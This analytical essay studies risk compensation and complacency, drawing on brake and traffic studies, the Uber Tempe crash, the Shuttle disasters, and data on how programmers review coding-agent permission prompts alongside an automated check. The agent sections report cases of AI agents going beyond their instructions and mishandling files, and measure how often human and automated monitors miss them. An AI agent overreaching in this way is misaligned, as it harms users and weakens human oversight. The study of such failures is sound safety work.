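The experiment could hardly have shown whether drivers offset all of the brakes' safety benefit or only part of it, so its finding of "no overall difference" in crash rates is weak support for Wilde. The brakes were expected to prevent only 10 to 15% of severe crashes. A study with two equal groups needs about 2,800 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, and one company's taxis are unlikely to have had that many in three years. The changes in driving are therefore better evidence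 of risk compensation than the crash rates are.

Later studies had similar results. Vrolix describes observations of taxis between Oslo and its airport, in which drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, while drivers without them stayed 2.8 seconds behind. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said the brakes' net benefit in ordinary cars was much lower than expected, because an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the gains. In Canada, insurers received 9% fewer claims for cars with the brakes, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost was about the same.

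A disappointing crash total doesn't always mean that drivers took more risk, though. Evans compared seven 1992 General Motors models that had anti-lock brakes as standard with their 1991 versions, which lacked them. On wet roads the newer cars were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They may have been hit more often because they stopped faster than the ordinary cars behind them could. On dry roads the newer cars hit the car ahead more often, by an estimated 23%, which looks more like risk-taking, but the standard error was 15 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance.

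### How much of the gain drivers give back

Across road safety, the offset varies widely. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* classifies 24 changes to cars, roads and rules, and finds results ranging from more safety than expected to less safety than before. Evans had to use judgement in classifying some of them, but the results vary too much to fit a theory that predicts full offset every time.

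In one experiment, drivers in a stationary car decided whether to cross in front of an oncoming one. A car with stronger acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used about three-quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. The result at painted pedestrian crossings was worse than if people had used up all the added safety. Relative to the number of people using them, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at marked crossings as at unmarked ones, perhaps because the paint made pedestrians more confident than drivers' behaviour justified.

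The results depend partly on whether drivers can notice the change. Evans expects drivers to respond to better brakes, handling and headlights, but knows of no measurable response to improvements they can't see, such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. A Finnish study of reflector posts, cited in the ILO Encyclopaedia, fits this pattern. Drivers went faster in the dark on 548 kilometres of randomly selected road with the posts than on 586 kilometres without them, and the study found no sign that the posts reduced accidents per kilometre.

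Seat belts are visible too, but they matter only once a crash happens, and drivers seem to respond to them very little. Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2 for laws that make people wear them. But Vrolix describes a Dutch experiment in which people who normally didn't wear a belt drove faster when made to wear one, and a reanalysis of British data that suggested 7 to 13% more injuries among pedestrians and cyclists after a belt law. Even these results fall far short of showing that riskier driving cancels the belts' benefit to the people wearing them.

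In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (2002), Wilde defended the theory, while Robertson and Pless opposed it. Robertson and Pless pointed to Newfoundland, where observers found no change in risky driving after a seat-belt law. They also noted that US car occupants' deaths per distance travelled fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and attributed 90% of the fall to changes in vehicles.

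Wilde could reply that the theory concerns deaths per hour or per head, not per kilometre. But deaths per kilometre fell by nearly two-thirds, so deaths per hour could have stayed the same only if Americans had driven almost three times as fast, which they didn't. Deaths per head are a better defence, since people did drive further, and Wilde argues that the long-run rate per head shows no downward trend after accounting for periods of high unemployment. But people also drive further as they get richer, so a steady rate per head wouldn't show that they were aiming for that rate. It is also unclear how a driver could notice and correct for a small change in the national accident rate.

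Some experimental evidence supports Wilde. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reports a simulator study in which participants could compensate for a change in risk by adjusting how they drove, and on some behaviours they overcompensated. Hoyes suggests that studies find less than full compensation when people have no suitable way to adjust. This could explain some of the conflicting results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a critic would first have to show that drivers could have compensated.

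The concept of risk compensation is still useful, because drivers do offset part of the gain from some safety measures that they can feel by taking more risk. *Give PrEP a chance*, a public-health paper about a drug that prevents HIV infection, urges researchers to move on from the concept and says that later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. Peltzman's finding of no benefit is indeed hard to reconcile with the fall in deaths.

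### Sweden changes sides

Better brakes are an imperfect analogy for a clean record because they change the car itself. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, on September 3, 1967, is closer. The press and television had given dire warnings. In a talk reported in Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987), John Adams of University College London said this produced a "national false sense of insecurity", in which people drove with great care and accident rates fell sharply for two months.

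According to Vrolix, accident rates returned to their previous levels within a year. Wilde's explanation is that people relaxed once they discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. Over those months, it was mainly drivers' beliefs that changed, because they had driven without incident. A clean record might reassure an organisation in a very similar way.

What drivers learned was also largely justified, since the heavy casualties that had been predicted never came. But each driver's own experience was weak evidence. In 1966 Swedish traffic killed or injured 22,743 people, and the country had nearly two million drivers, or about 90 for each casualty. Even if driving had become twice as dangerous, well over nine in ten drivers would have gone a year without a crash that hurt anyone. A few months without a crash therefore couldn't justify relaxing, though national statistics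 could have. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* describes a similar problem among young drivers, who may wrongly learn that risky driving is acceptable because nothing bad has happened to them.

The accident figures are harder to interpret than the usual story implies. Popular Science reports 1,313 deaths in 1965 and 1,077 in 1967, but eight months of 1967 came before the switch, and the government lowered speed limits at the same time. Casualties were also already falling. *Om åtgärder för att öka trafiksäkerheten* (Holmberg, 1968), a motion in the Swedish parliament, reports 24,931 people killed or injured in 1965, about 10% more than in 1966.

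The switch also removed a hazard, because almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers blind spots when they drove on the left. *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (Roesel, 2017) used Sweden to estimate the danger of this mismatch, and Roesel told Popular Science that it raised risk by about a third. Total deaths slowly rose again after 1967, but deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling. If Roesel is right, the extra caution disappeared while much of the benefit of better visibility remained. Sweden is therefore good evidence that people relax when a feared danger doesn't appear, but it does little to show that they return to a fixed level of risk.

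### From drivers to budget committees

A driver feels the effect of new brakes at the next corner and can respond within seconds, whereas the committee that sets an organisation's safety budget reads a report every few months, and its members are rarely the people who would be hurt. They may not perceive any risk, in which case they have none to bring back to a target level.

Evans argues that frequent, minor consequences influence driving more than rare, severe ones, so the prospect of a $20 fine slows traffic more than the danger of death does. The same is probably true of a committee, which faces costs and deadlines every quarter, while its members may never see a serious accident during their time on it. But this is a reason to expect too little safety investment whether or not there have been accidents.

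A clean record can also raise harm above its starting level. Suppose a system causes ten serious harms a year on average, and a new safeguard would prevent two of them if nobody changed their behaviour. Even if people use up the whole gain, harm only returns to ten. A quiet year prevents nothing, so if it leads the organisation to relax by the same amount, harm rises to twelve. Evans's formula can't represent this case, because the expected change is zero and multiplying it by any value of f gives zero.

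According to Wilde's theory, the extra accidents would eventually make people careful again. That might work for a taxi company, which has plenty of minor crashes to learn from. An organisation whose system rarely causes serious harm could go years without an accident that prompts more care, and the first one might be a disaster.

Unlike drivers, organisations can fix their precautions in advance. A rule that two people must check every release doesn't weaken when staff feel safe, as long as they follow it. The people who feel reassured may also have no control over the safety budget. The driving studies therefore give more reason to expect changes in everyday behaviour, such as programmers paying less attention when they supervise AI agents, than cuts in safety budgets, which none of the studies measured.

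### Whether safer methods lead to faster AI development

AI developers might respond to better safety methods by building more capable systems. For example, many developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes the models more reliable. This may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

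A simple economic model shows how large such an effect could be. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have already done, and let C be the level of capability that a laboratory then chooses. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the chance that it doesn't is e^(−C/S). More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. The laboratory gives a catastrophe a value of 0, a world without the system a value of k, and a safe system a value of C + k. It therefore chooses C to maximise

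(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k. If S is less than k, the laboratory builds nothing.

If k is zero, the laboratory considers a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does, which is full offset. If k is positive, which seems more reasonable, extra safety work can make a catastrophe more likely, because it leads a cautious laboratory to build AI it would otherwise not have built. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3, which could come from technology or regulation.

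| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Once capability reaches the limit, any further safety work reduces the danger. Aviation may have followed a similar path. Hardly anyone would fly if aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early improvements led to more flying and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, partly because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly.

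The laboratory in this model accepts more danger because it expects a larger benefit, which isn't a mistake by its own standards. People outside the laboratory may value that benefit less, and they would suffer the catastrophe too.

However, the extreme results depend on the formula for survival and on the assumption that fear of catastrophe limits the laboratory's speed. A laboratory already going as fast as its money, technology and rivals allow can't speed up in response to added safety, so safety work would make it safer. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, so people may not speed up much when the danger falls.

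The model also treats all safety work as making AI safer. Some of it, such as testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, mainly measures how dangerous the system is, and may make a laboratory more careful. And a laboratory may take years to respond to a better safety method, so researchers would find it hard to tell how much of its later progress was a response to that method.

This model can represent the effect of a clean record as a mistaken belief about S. Suppose the true value is 2, but a run of uneventful releases convinces the laboratory that it is 4. The laboratory then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1 and thinks it has a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its real chance is 22%, compared with 61% if it had judged the safety work correctly.

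## Programmers supervising AI agents: attention after many harmless requests

Vigilance is easier to measure among programmers than among drivers or committees, because programmers must repeatedly approve or refuse actions by the AI agents they supervise. A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, write code and run commands on a user's computer. A mistaken command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so many agents pause before a potentially harmful action and show a permission prompt, which describes the action and lets a person approve or refuse it. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so a programmer who uses an agent every day soon has a long history of harmless requests.

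Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks the high approval rate means many people click through commands by reflex.

The percentages alone don't show that users have stopped looking. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design. Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

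### One dangerous command among routine requests

Settings don't show how well people check the prompts they do see, but Anthropic's August 2026 post also reports an experiment that tested this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

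The testers refused 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a feature in which a separate AI check reviews actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the testers and the automated check overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
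|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused just 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, so they would have been a poor backup for it as well as a poor substitute.

They also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

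Anthropic published these results while promoting auto mode, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but the test conditions probably affected them. The testers had no project to lose, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could erase a month's work. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often working programmers would catch a dangerous command, though the true rate would have to be much higher before human review looked good.

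Auto mode may also catch "clearly dangerous" commands more reliably than the mistakes agents really make. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic concedes there that the feature is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through (Willison, 2026).

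The fall from 17% to 5% is the result most relevant to clean records, but it has several possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than track anyone's attention over time. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would also have been more likely to see a late command. It is unclear from Anthropic's post whether the timing was random.

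Even with random timing, the testers might have been tired. Fatigue would set in after 50 prompts whatever they contained, whereas a response to a clean record requires people to learn from 50 harmless requests that the next one is probably harmless too. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every tester the same number of prompts and putting a few obviously bad requests near the start for half the testers. If the clean record matters, that half should stay more alert.

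The decline also accounts for little of the overall failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would have missed five out of six if their attention had never slipped. A long run of harmless prompts may have made weak supervision weaker, but the supervision was weak to begin with. (Some testers may have brought habits from months of harmless prompts at work, which the experiment couldn't detect.)

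*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people did much better. It gave 113 people without a professional software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The studies don't contradict each other, because the tasks, people and automated reviewer all differed from Anthropic's. Another notable difference is that bad requests made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad request among dozens.

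A third group in Yan's experiment could set rules in advance, which ought to protect people from their own later inattention. But they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postpones the decision to another prompt and so can't prevent complacency. They then blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

### Why people miss rare failures

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too loosely, typically because it seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their two experiments used a flight simulation, with 40 participants and four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some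 participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

This result suggests that people check a system less once they think they know how it behaves. Either a clean record or a familiar error rate could have that effect. The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that a better system makes people more careless than a worse one.

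Complacency also depended on having other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Programmers usually do have other work, since they approve requests while thinking about the code or supervising another agent. Experience is unlikely to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

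Rare failures are harder to catch even when no automation is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching an image are more likely to miss a target if it seldom appears, which is a problem for radiologists and luggage screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

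*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people seem to miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. A programmer is partly right to want stronger evidence, because most commands that look suspicious are harmless when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 90% of dangerous commands look suspicious at a glance, and so do 5% of harmless ones. If one command in ten is dangerous, a suspicious-looking command has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is less than 2%.

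Approving the command may still be a mistake, because a 2% chance of erasing a customer database justifies spending half a minute reading it. People also miss some problems simply because they answer too quickly. In experiments, people who were allowed to correct their last answer could catch their own mistakes, but a programmer may not be able to take back an approval once the agent has deleted something. The rarity of problems is easier to change, for example by planting harmless test failures among the real requests or by showing people only the doubtful requests.

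### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at real use of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

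Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users haven't become careless and may be focusing their attention where it does more good. It is also sensible to intervene less if the agent needs less help. Some figures from Anthropic's own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

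The same figures could also appear if vigilance were falling. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, but once approval prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people were watching less closely. The reasons for interrupting don't show whether this happened. The most common reasons on Anthropic's list were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and the list doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

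Some of the change may have nothing to do with trust. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted it but took a while to change the setting. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study was published averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to skip approvals from the start.

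Both readings are probably right about some users. Choosing between them would require separate detection rates for beginners and experienced users, and counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure those.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. More than half said they were more likely to grant permission if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its maker. But about three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

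*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that programmers relax even when they still see danger. Most were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

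The survey can't show why. People who give agents more freedom may see more go wrong. But if developers approved actions without looking mainly because they believed agents had a clean record, those who knew of incidents should have been more careful. Habit and workload may make people less vigilant without lowering their estimate of the risk. If so, telling programmers about past accidents won't help much. Developers who gave agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

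Careful reading also takes time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A programmer then spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request. That is too long if the worst outcome is losing a file that has a backup, but well worth it if a company could lose its main database. Anthropic estimated in a February study that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its service for outside developers were irreversible, so it may often make sense to skip the routine requests and read the few that matter. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they encountered one, so people may not notice which requests matter.

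### From missed prompts to actual harm

Evidence that inattention leads to harm is less direct. In its August post, Anthropic describes using an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

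*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Paying closer attention to such a prompt wouldn't have helped much. The reports don't include how many tasks were run with and without automatic approval, so they can't show whether it makes an accident more likely per task.

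In response to its findings, Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with the automated check and stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing it uses. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users may have become less vigilant, but Anthropic took on more of the cost of protection.

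### Uber's test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's human operator had not stayed vigilant and that Uber had earlier reduced supervision. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the car to leave emergencies like this to the operator.

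The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Complacency is a plausible explanation, but nobody measured how closely she watched the road on her early trips, so we can only infer that her attention declined. She also deliberately broke the rules by watching a show, and she wasn't the only operator who did break them. Uber caught 18 operators violating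 its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors seldom reviewed the in-car video.

About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber said a new tablet made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. It did not cite a good safety record, so going by its stated reasons, this cut in supervision per car was not a response to good metrics.

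Uber also seems to have thought of the second operator mainly as a data collector. The NTSB pointed out that this person could also spot hazards, and that their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. An organisation can lose a safeguard without deciding to spend less on safety if it has classified the safeguard as something else. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own. That left a single, rarely checked operator as the main protection against software failure.

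When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

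## The Space Shuttle: successful flights and a shrinking safety effort

NASA is a clearer case than Uber. It twice reduced its checking of the Space Shuttle, partly because people in and around the agency had come to see the Shuttle as routine, and it lost a Shuttle and its crew after each reduction. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia disintegrated during re-entry on February 1, 2003. Most organisations keep the details of their safety decisions private, but official investigators published what NASA's managers had known, how they had interpreted earlier flights and how the safety effort had changed.

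### Damaged seals on successful flights

Each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel cases, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas in. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings, according to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. But a 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. In 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983 that let the Shuttle keep flying.

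By then the gas had damaged a ring in flight. The damage got worse over the next few years, and managers accepted more of it each time.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted further erosion, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
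| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision left a margin of about 5%, and the next year a ring in a nozzle joint lost almost twice as much material as the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if this assumption was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between the cases, where the backup was less reliable. The failure of one of those joints later destroyed Challenger.

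Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the Commission that reviewers checked whether new damage was "within our experience base". Under this test, every flight that came back with damage made similar damage easier to accept on the next one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request for Thiokol, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Marshall's managers later called the closure a mistake.

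The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Managers looked only at the seven flights with damage to the joints between the cases, and saw no pattern because the temperatures of those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F. Among all 24 flights, damage occurred on all four at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

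(The cold flights all took place after NASA raised the pressure in a leak test, which blew holes in the joints' protective putty and probably caused more erosion. But the pattern persists in the 15 flights from that point on. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times.)

The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The shuttle's flight record was therefore also poor evidence of how the joints would perform in that cold.

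### What 24 safe flights could prove

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to using earlier flights as evidence of safety. NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

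The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. This was too few flights to settle the disagreement over its risk, because a Shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk per flight has a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. With 95% confidence, NASA could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Experience with other rockets suggested a much higher risk than that. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman thought that even with special care a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

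Feynman's more important point was that the O-rings had eroded on some of the successful flights. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers would call that a failed design, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Nobody fully understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could be confident that it would stop at a third.

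The same 24 successful flights could justify either more confidence in the Shuttle's joints or serious alarm, depending on whether engineers counted near misses. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a sound joint damages its rings on 5% of flights and never destroys the Shuttle, while a weak joint damages them on 40% of flights and destroys the Shuttle on 4%. An engineer who considers the two equally likely and counts only losses sees 24 successes and lowers the probability of a weak joint from 50% to 27%. An engineer who also counts the seven flights with ring damage raises that probability to more than 99%.

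### Fewer people checking a busier program

The Rogers Commission also found, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", that NASA had reduced its safety investment. NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and then reduced or reorganised several of its safety, reliability and quality offices. Marshall's safety staff shrank as the flight rate rose, so fewer people had to check more hardware and anomalies. At NASA headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

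NASA also required less reporting of hardware problems. Before 1983, Marshall had to report all problems and trends with flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle's program managers in Houston. The director of safety at the Houston centre then proposed a change that ended most of this reporting, and later said that the old requirements had not been productive for the program's operational phase. A review of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 found that none had gone to the program managers.

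The Commission said the "apparent reason" for the reductions was a belief that routine flights needed less safety work. This supports the claim that a clean record reduces safety investment, although the word "apparent" indicates that investigators were inferring the motive. The flight record alone would have been weak evidence for that belief, since even a vehicle with a one-in-two chance of disaster on each flight has about a 6% chance of surviving four flights.

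Successful flights did not cause all of the decline. NASA's crew safety panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had effectively stopped work by 1980, before the Shuttle first flew. NASA had planned from the start to use the panel only until the end of flight testing. The label "operational" also served a political purpose. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight office after the accident, said the label had fooled nobody inside the program and was a signal to the public that NASA shouldn't have sent.

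It is harder to show that the reductions caused the accident. The Commission thought a properly functioning safety organisation might have prevented it, since nobody had analysed the trend in O-ring damage and nobody invited a safety representative to the final discussion about the cold. But several people had already noticed the danger, so more safety staff would have helped only if managers had listened to them. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that NASA could lose a flight. In August Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a briefing that the Commission considered detailed enough to require action before the next launch.

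### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why managers kept approving these flights. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes forming the hypothesis that the decisions were normal by the standards of people inside NASA, rather than reckless waivers of requirements, as was commonly thought. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing bad followed.

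Shuttle engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much. The Shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. Engineers then used that level of damage as the baseline for judging the next flight. Each step was small and had a technical argument behind it, so nobody had to decide to accept a large risk.

This process works largely through rules. A waiver required official forms and signatures, and the launch constraint required managers to present their reasons at each flight's review. Mulloy had the authority to lift the constraint and did so six times. Barkett and colleagues, who apply Vaughan's ideas to AI laboratories, conclude that more rules are unlikely to be enough, because people can follow them while their standards continue to slip.

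People at NASA followed the procedures for accepting the problem, but the Commission's evidence suggests that they broke at least one rule that might have exposed it. NASA required Marshall to tell the Shuttle's program managers about any launch constraint, and Marshall did not.

Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan writes that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineering analysis and the later successes had convinced people that flying was safe. The two accounts are compatible, since Feynman was criticising the inference from past success to safety and Vaughan was describing what the people who made it believed. If Vaughan is right, managers misread their record rather than just using it as an excuse, so better evidence could have changed their decision.

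The Commission's official verdict was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission found that the joints were hazardous and that the managers responsible, at both NASA and Thiokol, either knew this or "should have known" it. Vaughan's account fits the repeated technical reviews better, but "should have known" is also reasonable, since managers could have seen the temperature pattern from a complete list of flights.

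### Columbia and the "mature" Shuttle

NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, redesigned the booster joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, it announced that it would cut the Shuttle's budget by 3 to 5% a year for five years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the cuts to a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that its many layers of inspection had become bloated and costly. The safety paradox predicts this sort of complaint, because people can see what inspections cost but not the accidents they prevent.

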